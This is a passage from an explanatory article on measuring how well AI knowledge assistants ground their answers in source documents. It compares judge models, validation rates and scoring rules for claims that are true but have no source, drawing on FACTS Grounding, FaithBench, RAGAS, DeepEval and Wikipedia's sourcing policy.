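Differences in strictness between judges are larger. On the public half of the first FACTS test, before any disqualifications, GPT-4o's answers scored 86.7% with Gemini 1.5 Pro as the judge, 79.2% with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and 71.7% with GPT-4o itself. GPT-4o gave every model, not just itself, a lower score than the other two judges did. Claude 3.5 Sonnet ranked itself first on the public half but fourth on the private half.

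Averaging several judges reduces the advantage one of them might give its own answers, but it doesn't remove errors they share. All three judges in the first version missed most of the ungrounded answers in the 320, so averaging their scores still gives a result that is too high.

### A judge with worked examples

Judges can do better if they have human verdicts to learn from. *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* (Tamber, Bao and colleagues, 2025) presents FaithJudge, which the AI company Vectara developed with university researchers. Before judging a summary of an article, the judge model reads other summaries of the same article in which people have marked the unsupported passages.

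With OpenAI's o3-mini as the judge, set to a high level of reasoning, FaithJudge reached a balanced accuracy of 84% on FaithBench, a collection of article summaries on which earlier detectors had often disagreed. Balanced accuracy is the average of sensitivity and specificity, so guessing scores 50%. The same model without the worked examples reached at most 69%. GPT-5 scores 70% by this measure on the FACTS answers, which may be easier or harder to judge.

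FaithJudge's 84% comes from passing 176 of 203 clean summaries (87%) and catching 322 of 396 faulty ones (81%). At these rates, an observed pass rate of 70% would mean that about 75% of answers were actually clean, compared with 93% if the judge were GPT-5 with the revised FACTS prompt. The calculation leaves out about a fifth of the summaries, which human annotators put in two categories between clean and faulty, so FaithJudge would do less well on a full mixture of answers. Letting several models vote did not beat o3-mini alone.

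FaithJudge needs human-marked answers about the same source document, so it can't check live answers to new questions. It would suit a company's fixed test set, which reuses the same questions and documents for every release. People could mark the first few versions' answers to each question, and the company could then give the judge those marked answers when it marks the next version.

### When the judge changes the result

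A small pilot study from November 2026 shows how replacing the judge can affect a comparison. Mohammadi (2026), in *When the Knowledge Runs Out*, wrote 30 test cases on subjects such as visas and university admission. Each case has a three-part question and reference material that may cover only some of the parts. Claude Haiku 4.5 and the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B answered every case five times. A judge then gave a verdict on each part of the answers. One possible verdict was that the part was answered correctly from the material but included an unsupported claim.

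Haiku was the first judge, and Mohammadi then had the stronger Claude Sonnet 5.5 judge the same answers. The table gives the share of covered parts in which each judge found an added claim.

| Answers from | Told to keep to the material? | Haiku as judge | Sonnet as judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | No | 25% | 56% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | No | 26% | 41% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Yes | 2% | 17% |
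| Llama 3.1 8B | Yes | 8% | 19% |

Haiku's verdicts alone would suggest that the instruction had almost eliminated added claims from Haiku's answers. The choice of judge also affected which model looked better. Without the instruction, Haiku rated its own share of correctly handled parts 10 points above Llama's, while Sonnet rated the two models about level. Haiku may have favoured its own answers, but it was lenient with Llama's too, so most of the difference is probably due to general leniency.

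Many of the claims that remained after the models were given the instruction were subtle. For example, the material said that "many job sites prohibit bots", and the answer turned this into a flat "no". Mohammadi labelled samples of 30 parts himself, without seeing the judge's verdicts, and found these cases difficult too. He and Haiku agreed on 28 of 30 parts before he introduced the verdict for added claims, but on only 18 afterwards, so the good result under the old marking rules did not show how well the judge would do under the new ones. He attributed five of the 12 disagreements to his own mistakes, three to clear misses by the judge, and four to borderline wording. With clearer rules, he agreed with Haiku on 20 parts of a new sample and with Sonnet on 22.

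He also tried RAGAS, a widely used tool that scores the share of an answer's statements that the source supports. RAGAS found a fault in all 20 answers, so it agreed with his labels on the 15 that had one and was wrong about all five clean answers. It counted "I don't have that information" as unsupported, so a company that used RAGAS in this way would penalise correct refusals.

With 30 cases, one human labeller and two judges from the same company, the pilot can't give general error rates. But it shows that a clear difference between two assistants' scores may come from the judge.

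### Tying a minimum score to its judge

If a company wants 90% of its assistant's answers to be fully grounded, the minimum score it should require depends on the judge and the prompt, and may not be 90%. The table below uses the validation rates above and assumes they hold for the company's answers.

| Judge and prompt | Score if 100% are grounded | Score if 90% are grounded | Score if 80% are grounded |
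|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, original FACTS prompt | 93% | 91% | 89% |
| GPT-5, revised FACTS prompt | 73% | 69% | 65% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, revised FACTS prompt | 83% | 80% | 77% |
| FaithJudge with o3-mini | 87% | 80% | 73% |

When GPT-5 judges with the original prompt, an assistant that gets 10% of its answers wrong scores only two points higher than one that gets 20% wrong, so no minimum score set with that judge could reliably separate them. FaithJudge scores them seven points apart, which is a better reason to choose it than how closely its scores match the true rates.

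A minimum score should therefore name the judge model and its exact version, the full prompt, and the marking rules, and give the sensitivity and specificity that the team measured. What the team has to do after a change depends on what changed:

- **The judge or the prompt:** the human labels are still valid. The team runs the new judge on the stored answers, counts the four groups again, and works out the new minimum.
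- **The marking rules:** people have to label the answers again, because the old labels apply a different definition of grounded.
- **The assistant:** its answers may now contain different faults, so people need to label a new random sample of them.

Two people should label the answers separately and then compare, as with reference answers, and neither should see the judge's verdicts. A good assistant produces few ungrounded answers, so the team may have to add faulty answers from earlier versions to measure specificity. Even with the 68 ungrounded answers in the FACTS validation, GPT-5's specificity could plausibly be anywhere from about 56% to 78%. It also helps to set aside some labelled answers that aren't used in the search for a good prompt. Cheng and colleagues picked their judges by their results on the 320 answers, so those judges probably look slightly better on these answers than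 they would on new ones.

The stored answers are useful even when nobody has changed anything on purpose. With its randomness setting at zero, one model Mohammadi tested answered a case the same way in nine of ten runs on one day and the opposite way in all three runs six days later. A judge on another company's servers could shift in the same way. A team should therefore re-run the judge on the stored answers before each release and investigate any change in the two rates before trusting the new score.

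## Claims that are true but have no source

Even a judge that made no mistakes would leave some claims in dispute. The claim about aspirin and heart attacks is true but has no source, so it counts as a failure under groundedness and a success under factuality. Anyone who sets a minimum score has to choose between these treatments, and researchers disagree about which is right.

### What makes a claim true but unsourced

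A claim is true but unsourced if it meets three conditions when the assistant gives its answer:

- It is true.
- No source passage supports it.
- No source passage contradicts it.

The last condition excludes true claims that conflict with their source, as "£70 a day" would have in the travel-policy example. The second condition excludes valid inferences, such as the 31 March deadline, because the passages support them.

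Some inferences are harder to classify. *Faithfulness-Aware Uncertainty Quantification for Fact-Checking the Output of Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Fadeeva, Rubashevskii and colleagues, 2025) describes a passage stating that most chestnuts ripen within a 10-to-30-day period. A model's output claimed that this period is the best time to harvest them. An automatic measure of support gave the claim 0.61 on a scale from 0 to 1. A useful test is whether the reader needs another fact about the subject to get from the passage to the claim. Here they do, because the passage gives no reason to harvest chestnuts as soon as they ripen.

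Common knowledge, such as "France uses the euro", can meet all three conditions, but whether it needs a source depends on who is reading. Markers will agree more often if they record whether a passage supports the claim before deciding whether to excuse it from needing a source.

As with groundedness, the result depends on whether all retrieved passages count or only the cited ones. Amani, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents*, checked answers from ChatGPT, Claude and Grok against the web pages behind them. Depending on the system and setting, between 14% and 53% of claims had support only in pages that the assistant had retrieved but not cited. The remedy for an unsourced claim depends on where its support is:

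| Where the support is | What would fix the answer |
|---|---|
| In a retrieved passage that the answer doesn't cite | A citation |
| In the assistant's documents, but the search missed it | A better search |
| Only outside the assistant's documents | A new document |
| Nowhere that anyone can find | Removing the claim, since nobody can show that it is true |

### How often added content is true

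The choice between the two treatments would matter little if nearly everything models added were false. Two studies of news summaries, published a year apart, seem to disagree about whether nearly all of it is false.

Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020), in *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, had four systems summarise 500 BBC articles in one sentence each. Three annotators marked any words that the article didn't support, and recorded whether the system had added new information or garbled what was in the article. Annotators then used the article, Wikipedia and Google to check whether the summaries with unsupported words were true. For the best system, BERTS2S, 73.1% of summaries contained something unsupported. Only 7.8% of all summaries contained something unsupported but were true, which is about one in nine of those with unsupported content. Maynez and colleagues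 report that over 90% of the new information was wrong.

In *Hallucinated but Factual!*, Cao, Dong and Cheung (2021) labelled 2,838 entities, such as names, places, dates and numbers, in 800 summaries that the BART model generated from articles in the same BBC collection. The source articles supported 1,921 of the entities, and another 55 misused information from the articles. The remaining 862 had no basis in the articles, but 441 of these (51%) were true.

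| | Maynez and colleagues | Cao and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Four systems, of which BERTS2S did best | BART |
| What gets a verdict | The whole summary | One name, place, date or number |
| When it counts as true | All three annotators judge the whole summary to be true | A labeller confirms the entity, often by searching the web |

Much of the gap probably arises because Maynez and colleagues judged whole summaries, while Cao and colleagues judged each added entity. In one of Maynez and colleagues' examples, a system wrote about a Conservative MP called Zac Goldwin who wanted to be Labour's candidate in the 2016 London mayoral election. The year is correct, although the article doesn't give it, but there was no such MP, so the summary is false. Cao and colleagues would have counted the year as a true addition. If each added entity has a 51% chance of being true, independently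 of the others, a summary with two has a 26% chance of being entirely true, and one with three has a 13% chance.

The labelling rules and the model also affect these figures. Requiring three annotators to agree lowers the share of summaries that count as true. Cao and colleagues used a different strict rule, counting an entity as false if a search neither confirmed nor disproved it. In the earlier study, 6.6% of BERTS2S's additions were true, compared with 2.2% for a system that had not first learned from a large body of general text. Neither study separates the effects of the rules from those of the model. For a knowledge assistant, the 51% figure is more relevant because testers usually judge an answer claim by claim.

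### Benign, questionable and unwanted additions

A true addition can be welcome or irritating, and Bao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *FaithBench*, try to record the difference. They had people label the doubtful words in summaries by ten models from 2024, the collection on which Tamber and colleagues later tested FaithJudge:

- **Benign:** the passage doesn't support the words, but general knowledge, common sense or reasoning does, and a reader would accept them. One passage gives the price of Tesla's Model S, and the summary adds that Tesla makes the car.
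- **Questionable:** people disagree about whether the words go beyond the passage. A train is 2 hours 45 minutes late, and the summary makes it "almost 3 hours".
- **Unwanted:** the words contradict the passage, or are neither supported nor true.

Each summary takes the worst label that any of its words received. The shares below come from Bao and colleagues' cumulative figures.

| Model | No addition | Benign | Questionable | Unwanted |
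|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 34% | 13% | 13% | 39% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 16% | 21% | 13% | 49% |
| Command-R | 7% | 10% | 10% | 74% |
| Average of all ten models | 23% | 10% | 10% | 56% |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet's ranking shows why the labels are useful. It ties for seventh among the ten models if every addition counts as a fault, but comes fourth if only unwanted additions count.

The benign share doesn't estimate how many unsourced claims are true. The summaries are unusually hard cases, and a summary with one benign and one unwanted addition appears only in the last column. The benign label also covers some inferences that the passage arguably supports. Annotators agreed well on which summaries were clean and which had unwanted content, but much less on the two labels in between. In one published example that seems to break the rules, the passage reports 77,984 confirmed cases across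 China and other countries in February 2020, and the summary adds that they were cases of a disease. The annotators labelled this addition unwanted, although it is true and nearly any reader would know it.

### Evidence from newer models

Fadeeva and colleagues gave four small open models 76 questions, each with three Wikipedia passages. A version of GPT-4o with web search labelled the claims in the models' answers, and people rechecked the ones it marked as false or unverifiable. Between 54% and 65% of the claims had no support in the passages, yet 89% to 91% of all claims were true.

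Together these figures give a minimum for the share of unsupported claims that were true. For Gemma 4B, 54.5% of claims lacked support and 11.2% were false or unverifiable. Even if every false or unverifiable claim was also unsupported, at least 43.3% of all claims were unsupported but true, which is 79% of the unsupported claims. The same calculation gives 84% to 86% for the other three models. But the models were told to make as many claims from their own knowledge as from the passages, and some questions were on well-documented subjects, such as how solar power generates electricity. If an assistant added claims about a company's expense rules, a smaller share of them would surely be true.

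*ReportBench* (Li, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) tested systems that research a subject on the web and write a long report. Two Gemini models looked up each uncited statement that was not common knowledge. They accepted 96% of these statements from OpenAI's Deep Research and 82% from o3 with a search tool. The highest share, 98.5%, was for Gemini 2.5 Flash, which was also one of the judges. Some of the statements may have had a source among the pages the system had read.

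Amani and colleagues' results for 2026 models are less reassuring. At least 15% to 20% of claims had no support in any page the assistant had retrieved. On a five-point scale for factuality, such claims from GPT-5.3 averaged 2.60, while claims supported by the citation next to them averaged 3.47. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Grok 4.3 also scored lowest on claims without a source. These scores are not very reliable. When three people rated 30 answers for factuality, they agreed about as often as chance would predict, and the judge came within one point of their median rating only two-thirds of the time. The averages also don't show what share of the claims were true.

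Unsourced claims are hard even to count. *The Wisdom of the Loudest* (2026), an audit of Reddit's AI search, ran two automatic checkers on 2,000 claims. One flagged 28.8% as unsupported and the other 11.0%, and only 8.7% of the claims failed both checks. Because the results vary this much, a company can't rely on another study to estimate what share of its assistant's unsourced claims are true. It needs to label a sample from its own assistant.

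### Why such claims might count as failures

The argument for strictness is that readers can't check an unsourced claim against the documents. A grounded claim can come with a link to a page, but readers have to research an unsourced one themselves. Many additions are public facts that anyone can look up in seconds, such as the currency of France. But an employee who can't find the company's policy on alcohol in its documents has nowhere else to look.

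A second reason for strictness is that the assistant can't show evidence for the claim, even though the claim is true. The employee sees the same confident sentence whether the model remembered correctly or not. Defenders of unsourced claims can reply that a model's memory is a kind of evidence and that the model's probabilities indicate how good it is, but the two signals described here are too weak to replace a source, and the reader doesn't see them. Cao and colleagues compared how likely a model found an entity before and after it saw the article, and used the result to separate true entities from false ones with 91% accuracy. About 85% of the entities in their data were true, so a program that called everything true would have been right about 85% of the time. Fadeeva and colleagues looked only at unsupported claims and used the probability that the model gave each claim without the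 passages. In a random pair of one true and one false claim, this picked out the false one about 67% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

The same habit of drawing on memory produces both true and false additions. In the travel-policy answer, the true claim about the euro and the false claim about alcohol both came from the model's memory. How accurate a model is from memory depends heavily on the questions. In *Trust or Abstain?*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) had Llama 3.1 8B answer from memory alone, and it was right on 81% of questions from one collection and 23% from another.

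Penalising unsourced claims even when they are true makes sense because tests are too small to reliably find the false ones. Counting only false claims would avoid punishing the assistant for mistakes it hasn't made, but it would require larger tests. Suppose a test finds 30 unsourced claims, all of them true. The false share in ordinary use could still be nearly 10%, because at that rate a sample of 30 would contain no false claims about 5% of the time. The team can therefore conclude that its assistant draws on memory, but not that this is safe.

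The last reason is that a model's memory goes stale when documents change. In *Cited but Unused*, Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026) asked six open models questions, then changed a fact in the retrieved passages, usually a date, to a false one and asked again. The models repeated the original value in 1.2% to 15.7% of the cases with a clear result. When the new date was only two to five years from the original, which is closer to an ordinary update, the rates for the two models tested were 4.6% and 8.5%. Within one model family, the rate generally rose with size. In the four larger models, 89% to 100% of these remembered claims carried a citation, even though the edited passages no longer contained the original value. An automatic check of whether the passages supported a claim did no better than chance at identifying the remembered claims.

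These claims conflicted with the edited passages, so they weren't unsourced, but they show how an assistant can keep stating a remembered fact after the documents change. An unsourced claim is even harder to correct because there is no document to update.

For facts that change, the best reason to insist on a source seems to be that a company can correct its own documents but usually can't correct the memory of a model it rents from another company. Documents go stale too, as the £60 meal limit did. In Abbas and colleagues' experiment, the remembered value was normally the true one, so the models that ignored the passages were right. Some facts never change, so a model's memory of them doesn't go stale.

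### Why they might be acceptable

Readers often need facts that a document's author took for granted. In Cao and colleagues' example, an article refers to "Mr Juncker", and the summary calls him European Commission President Jean-Claude Juncker. Journalists add facts too. Maynez and colleagues found that 73.1% of the BBC's own one-sentence summaries contained information that was missing from the article text. They conclude that additions are acceptable if they are true and improve the summary.

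The BBC figure exaggerates how much journalists add. The sentences were introductions to the articles, and the dataset separates them from the text below, so a fact given only in the introduction looks like an addition. The journalist also knew where the fact came from. Neither study tested whether the additions helped readers understand more. Background can also go out of date. Juncker left the post in 2019, so a model that relies on outdated training data could give the title to the wrong person.

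Source collections are also incomplete, and an assistant that never goes beyond them will sometimes withhold a correct answer. In the collection where Llama 3.1 8B was right 81% of the time from memory, it was right only 57% of the time when it had to use the supplied passages. Zhu and colleagues chose collections where the model's memory and the text conflicted, so these passages were worse than most companies' documents. Still, the result shows that following a source can make answers less accurate.

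Michaels and Johnson (2026), in *DS@GT ARC at LongEval*, found signs of the same conflict on scientific questions, each supplied with ten papers. GPT-5.5's answers scored 0.76 for relevance, but the papers supported only 56% of their claims. The smaller Gemma 4 31B scored 0.53, with 74% of claims supported. When they filtered out weak passages and unsupported citations, Gemma's share of supported claims rose to 78% and its relevance fell to 0.48, but these changes were small and, with 47 questions, could be due to chance. The relevance measure also penalises refusals, and the comparison didn't establish whether GPT-5.5's unsupported claims were true.

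If an assistant fills a gap in the documents from memory, the people responsible for the documents never learn that the gap exists. If it says that the documents don't cover the question, those people can add the missing page, and then every later answer has a source. This works well for questions that many people ask, but it doesn't help the person who needed the answer today.

Useful warnings are the hardest case for strict scoring. Under an all-or-nothing rule like the one in FACTS Grounding, an answer that would otherwise pass fails if it includes a single true warning from the assistant's memory. Developers who train an assistant to raise that score will teach it to leave warnings out. False warnings also do harm, for instance when one leads someone to stop taking a medicine they need. That is a reason to find a source for a warning, but it doesn't show that leaving the warning out is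 safer. The next section covers scoring rules that avoid this all-or-nothing choice.

### Wikipedia's rule on sources

Wikipedia's editors have argued about unsourced claims for much longer than the builders of knowledge assistants have, and their rules deal with several of the same problems. Wikipedia's verifiability policy, as worded in April 2024, requires that readers be able to check that information comes from a reliable source. Even an editor who is certain that a fact is true can't add it unless a reliable source has already published it.

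Wikipedia's verifiability policy requires everything in an article to be verifiable, but an editor has to cite a source only for quotations, contentious statements about people who are living or recently died, and anything that somebody has challenged or is likely to challenge. An uncited claim can therefore be acceptable if a source for it exists. The documentation for Wikipedia's *Citation needed* template exempts common facts, such as "The Moon orbits the Earth", but requires a source for statistics. *Likely to be challenged*, an explanatory essay on Wikipedia, says that editors take "likely" to mean a better than even chance.

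The burden of proof is on the editor who adds or restores a claim. Other editors may remove a claim that lacks a needed citation, or mark it "citation needed" and allow time for somebody to find a source. But the policy calls for immediately removing any contentious statement about a living person that has no good source. Exceptional claims need several high-quality sources.

Under these rules, "France uses the euro" can stay in the travel-policy answer without a citation. A correct statement about the hotel limit that came from an uncited page needs a link to that page. An employee with a bar bill would certainly challenge the statement about alcohol, so the assistant has to find the rule or leave the statement out.

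The comparison with Wikipedia has limits. A Wikipedia article stays online, where thousands of people may read it and question a doubtful sentence. An assistant's answer usually has only one reader, who may act on it within minutes, before anyone could respond to a "citation needed" label. Wikipedia's editors can also use any reliable publication, so they can find a source for almost any true and useful claim. A company may restrict its assistant to a few hundred documents, in which case a strict sourcing rule would exclude more of those claims.

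### A warning, a date and a legal rule

Suppose a cleaner asks an assistant how to remove limescale from a sink that still has bleach in it. The assistant has the manual for an acidic descaler, which explains how long to leave the product on but doesn't warn about bleach. The assistant gives the instructions and adds from memory that mixing the two can release chlorine gas. The warning is true, and leaving it out could put the cleaner in hospital. Even if it were false, the cleaner would only spend an extra minute rinsing the sink. The reasons for strictness are weak here, because the chemistry won't go out of date and public safety advice covers it. The assistant should give the warning and make clear that it isn't from the manual. The manual is still at fault for omitting the warning, and whoever maintains it needs to know.

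A date added to a news summary may be a valid inference from the source. Maynez and colleagues classed "2016" as new information in summaries of the article about the London mayoral race, since the text never gives the year of the election. But the article says the mayor will step down "next year", so a reader who knows it was published in 2015 could work out the year. The claim is therefore unsourced if the system receives only the text, but a valid inference if it also receives the publication date. Including the year helps readers, particularly those who find the summary years later. But a model that supplies the year from memory may pick the wrong election when the article is about one of a regular series. Giving the system the publication date removes this problem, and a tester can then reasonably count a date that the system can't derive as a failure.

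Suppose a law firm's assistant has the firm's guides to contracts but nothing on time limits. A trainee asks how long a client has to sue over an unpaid invoice, and the assistant answers "six years" without a citation. For an ordinary contract in England and Wales, this is correct under the Limitation Act 1980. In Scotland the usual period is five years, and the assistant would probably have sounded just as sure about a Scottish client. The trainee can't put the rule in a letter without finding the statute, so the unsourced answer saves little work, and a trainee who skips the check may tell a Scottish client that there is a year left when the time has run out. The answer is still of some use, because it gives the trainee something to look for. But since the statute is public and easy to find, the firm has good reason to count the answer as a failure until the assistant can cite it.

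## Ways of scoring true but unsourced claims

A company can pass or fail every true but unsourced claim, leave some of them out of the count, check them a second time, or fail only the claims that contradict its documents. In the travel-policy example, the policy supports claims 1 to 3 (receipts, the £60 limit and the 31 March deadline) and contradicts claim 4 (expense claims go to the line manager). It doesn't mention claim 5 (France uses the euro) or claim 6 (the company never covers alcohol). Only claims 1, 3 and 5 are true. The answer can score from 33% to 83%, depending on the scoring rule.

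| Rule | Claims that pass | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Strict groundedness | 1, 2, 3 | 3 of 6 (50%) |
| Leaving out claims that need no source | 1, 2, 3 (claim 5 is not counted) | 3 of 5 (60%) |
| Accepting unsupported claims that a second check finds true | 1, 2, 3, 5 | 4 of 6 (67%) |
| Failing only contradicted claims | 1, 2, 3, 5, 6 | 5 of 6 (83%) |
| Requiring both support and truth | 1, 3 | 2 of 6 (33%) |

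### Strict groundedness

Under strict groundedness, a claim passes only if the source passages support it. RAGAS, the scoring tool Mohammadi tried, follows this rule, as Ragas' *Faithfulness* describes.

The rule is cheap because it needs no reference set. Ji, Kwak and colleagues (2026) put the cost per claim of *MedRAGChecker*, their tool for checking medical answers, at $0.02 with GPT-4.1 and $0.0004 with small models trained on GPT-4.1's verdicts. Checking 500 answers with 12 claims each would therefore cost $120 with GPT-4.1 or $2.40 with the small models. Small models can also do this well. *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?* (2026) reports that small models trained to decide whether one text follows from another did consistently better than language models that rated their confidence in each claim.

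A strict score misses the outdated £60 limit and penalizes the claim about the euro as much as the invented rule about alcohol.

Judges can apply the rule too loosely or too strictly. Langfuse, which makes tools for monitoring language models, warns in *How to evaluate RAG faithfulness with LLM-as-a-judge* that judges tend to mark true statements as supported unless the prompt forbids outside knowledge. A judge that did this would pass the euro claim and give the travel answer 67%. Mohammadi found that RAGAS counted arithmetic on supplied figures as unsupported, so it might fail the 31 March deadline and give the answer 33%.

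*The AI Consumer Index (ACE)* (2025), a benchmark of 400 everyday tasks from the company Mercor, goes further and deducts points for ungrounded claims. A judge compares each response with a checklist of requirements, such as that two recommended laptops cost no more than 800 Canadian dollars. On shopping and gaming items that need a grounding check, a response scores +1 if it meets the requirement and the web pages support what it states, 0 if it doesn't meet the requirement, and −1 if it appears to meet it but the pages don't support it. Gemini 3 Pro averaged −54% on shopping items that required links, so at least 54% of those items scored −1.

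If each travel claim were an item on such a checklist, the answer would score 3 − 3 = 0. Leaving out the three unsupported claims would raise the answer's strict score from 50% to 100%, but its ACE-style score only from 0 to 50%, because the checklist is fixed and the missing items would still count in the denominator.

The penalty discourages guessing, but it applies to true claims too. A correct price that the web pages don't show scores −1, which is worse than giving no price. The benchmark's makers noticed that the grounding checks made a few errors because models use such varied websites, so some −1 scores may be wrong.

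### Leaving out claims that need no source

FACTS Grounding (Cheng et al.) counts claims that need no source as passes instead of excluding them. This choice doesn't matter when the whole answer gets one verdict, but it affects a claim-level score. The travel answer scores 4 of 6 if the euro claim counts as a pass and 3 of 5 if it is excluded, so a team has to state which method it uses.

Google Cloud's *Check grounding with RAG* describes a commercial service that also sorts claims this way. The service labels each claim as needing a grounding check or not, and returns no citations for those that don't.

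A judge may exempt a false claim because it sounds like common knowledge. For instance, a lenient judge might exempt claim 6 as well, which would raise the score to 3 of 4 and remove the invented rule from the results. A team can reduce this risk by writing down which kinds of claim are exempt and reporting how many exemptions the judge grants. Langfuse recommends not counting questions back to the user or statements such as "I could not find this in the documentation" as claims. The judge can usually decide on exemptions and support in the same request, so the main extra work is agreeing on the list.

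### Giving unsupported claims a second check

The two-step check separates true additions from false ones:

1. Split the answer into claims.
2. Compare each claim with the source passages and label it supported, contradicted or unsourced.
3. Compare every claim that isn't supported with the trusted reference set, and label it true, false or undecidable.
4. Report how many claims got each label before combining them into a score.

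The idea comes from *RAGChecker* (Ru, Qiu and colleagues, 2024), which presents a set of measures developed at Amazon. It calls a correct unsupported claim "self-knowledge" and an incorrect one "hallucination". LatticeFlow AI, a company that sells evaluation tools, uses the same distinction in *RAG Hallucination*. Its judge splits the answer into claims, checks them against the retrieved text, and compares the unsupported ones with a reference answer. A claim counts as a full hallucination if it fails both checks and as half of one if it is partly correct. The travel answer contains two hallucinations (claims 4 and 6), so its hallucination rate is 33% and the other 67% of its claims pass.

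That result assumes the reference confirms the euro claim. LatticeFlow AI compares claims only with the reference answer to the question, and has no label for claims that the answer doesn't address. A suitable reference answer for the travel question would cover the £70 limit, the receipts and the deadline, but not the French currency. The euro claim would then count as a hallucination, and the score would drop to 50%. To avoid this, the second check needs a wider reference, such as an encyclopedia for public facts and the finance team for company rules.

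Contradicted claims should get the second check too. If the assistant had written that the meal limit was £70, the policy would have contradicted it, but the second check would have found it true. The team would then know that the policy was out of date.

The extra checking time depends on how many claims lack support. If 600 of 6,000 claims are unsupported and a person needs two minutes to check each one, the work takes 20 hours. The claim with the outdated £60 limit still passes, because supported claims never reach the second check. The combined score also doesn't show how often the assistant relies on its memory, so the team needs to publish the separate counts.

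### Undecidable claims and shared mistakes

Some claims remain undecidable because the reference set doesn't cover them. If nobody had written down the company's rule on alcohol, the travel answer's score could be 4 of 6 or 5 of 6. In a larger test of 1,000 claims, 900 might be supported, 50 unsupported but true, 20 false and 30 undecidable. The score would then be between 95% and 98%. If the minimum is 96%, the team should count the undecidable claims as failures until someone who knows the subject has checked them. Checking all 30 would take about an hour at two minutes each.

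Judges need an explicit option to leave a claim undecided. In the FACTS memory test, Cheng and colleagues added the label "unknown" for cases where the judge couldn't tell whether an answer matched the reference, and found that this improved the judge's accuracy.

If a judge treats gaps in the reference as evidence against a claim, it will report errors that don't exist. Ji and colleagues checked medical claims against retrieved text and two databases of facts about drugs and diseases. With the text alone, they labelled 29.2% of claims as contradicted. Adding a database that covered 63% of the relevant pairs of terms raised this to 34.2%, and adding one that covered 94% lowered it to 25.2%. They attribute the difference mainly to coverage, although the databases also held different kinds of information.

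The second judge may also make the same factual errors as the assistant. An assistant writes an unsourced claim because its training made that claim likely, and a judge with similar training will probably accept it. A judge that relied on its training alone might confirm the alcohol rule because so many other companies have one. If 200 of the 600 unsupported claims are false, a judge that accepts 5% of the false claims misses 10 errors, while one that accepts half of them because of similar training misses 100. The overall score differs by only 1.5 points, so the team could easily overlook the problem.

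The judge model should have to quote a passage from the reference set for every claim it labels true or false, and label the rest undecidable. Using a judge from another company may help, but models from different companies learn from much of the same text, so people still need to check a sample of its verdicts.

### Failing only contradicted claims

A more lenient rule fails a claim only if the sources contradict it. The "hallucination rate" in *MedRAGChecker* counts errors this way, while a separate faithfulness score gives the share of claims the sources support.

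DeepEval, a popular testing tool, calls its version "faithfulness", which is easy to misread. The documentation page *Faithfulness* counts a claim as truthful if it does not contradict the retrieved text, and the option to penalise ambiguous claims is off by default. DeepEvalEx's *Faithfulness Metric*, which documents a version for another programming language, gives the formula as supported claims plus "idk" claims, divided by all claims. Yet according to the Q&A on DeepEval's page, a true claim fails if the retrieved text doesn't contain it. In another mode, a different kind of judge scores the whole answer, with half the weight given to whether the text supports every claim. Two teams reporting DeepEval faithfulness scores may therefore have used different rules.

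*Benchmarking Retrieval Strategies for Biomedical Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Bal and Puhan, 2026) provides the clearest evidence against using this rule alone. Bal and Puhan used DeepEval to score GPT-4o-mini's answers to 250 medical research questions. With retrieved documents, faithfulness ranged from 0.893 to 0.902 across search methods. Without any documents, it rose to 0.978 because there was nothing for the answers to contradict. The model had instructions to say when the evidence was insufficient, so many of the answers without documents may have been refusals.

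In the travel answer, the scoring rule misses the £60 limit and the invented alcohol rule. It is also no cheaper than strict groundedness, since the judge has to read the same passages.

The rule makes more sense when the reference can't list everything that might be true, as in the FACTS image test, where the list of facts for each picture can't include every detail. Cheng and colleagues found that 64.7% of GPT-5's answers avoided contradictions, compared with 58.8% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's. But Gemini covered the essential facts more often, and when answers had to do both, the two models' scores were too close to separate.

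### Requiring both support and truth

The strictest rule passes only claims that are both supported and true. It is the only one of the five that fails the £60 limit claim, so it tests the documents as well as the assistant. Each failure needs a label for its cause, because the score alone doesn't show who has to fix it. The finance team has to correct the £60 limit, while the assistant's developers have to deal with the alcohol claim.

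The rule takes a lot of time to apply because someone has to check whether every supported claim is true. If 5,400 of 6,000 claims have support, checking them at two minutes per claim takes 180 hours. A team can check a random sample instead, or look for known errors automatically. *Orbit AI* (2026), a test of assistants on company questions, uses lists of expected and forbidden values as part of a rough automatic check. The travel company could include £60 in such a list, but the check would catch only errors the company already knew about.

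*MedRAGChecker* applies a limited version of the rule. In one example, a retrieved passage seems to support the claim that aspirin is safe for children with viral infections. The passage doesn't mention Reye's syndrome, a rare but dangerous condition linked to giving children aspirin. The text checker puts the probability of support at 0.93, but the medical database scores the claim only 0.05, and the tool rejects it. The database can override the text only when the two conflict this strongly, which happened for about 12% of the claims the tool could look up. Ji and colleagues report that the database corrected 72% of the verdicts it changed on drug side effects, but worsened 23% of those it changed on general lifestyle advice.

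### How the choice of rule can reverse a ranking

Suppose a company is choosing between two assistants and has checked 100 claims from each. Assistant A often adds facts from memory, most of them true. Assistant B stays closer to the documents.

| | Assistant A | Assistant B |
|---|---|---|
| Supported and true | 78 | 86 |
| Supported but false | 2 | 4 |
| Unsourced but true | 14 | 2 |
| Unsourced and false | 5 | 5 |
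| Contradicted and false | 1 | 3 |

Four of A's true but unsourced claims, and one of B's, are common knowledge that needs no source.

| Rule | Assistant A | Assistant B | Leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict groundedness | 80% | 90% | B |
| Leaving out claims that need no source | 83% | 91% | B |
| Accepting unsupported claims that are true | 94% | 92% | A |
| Failing only contradicted claims | 99% | 97% | A |
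| Requiring both support and truth | 78% | 86% | B |

A makes fewer false claims than B (8 versus 12), but B's users can check more of what they read. The company has to decide which advantage matters more before it looks at the scores.

Ru and colleagues found a similar reversal when they tested several models on 4,162 questions. With keyword search, the retrieved text supported 88.4% of the claims from the small Llama 3 8B and 87.9% of GPT-4's. But GPT-4 made more correct claims from memory, and counting those puts it ahead, 91.3% to 90.2%. These gaps are small, and the method counts a claim as correct only if the reference answer contains it.

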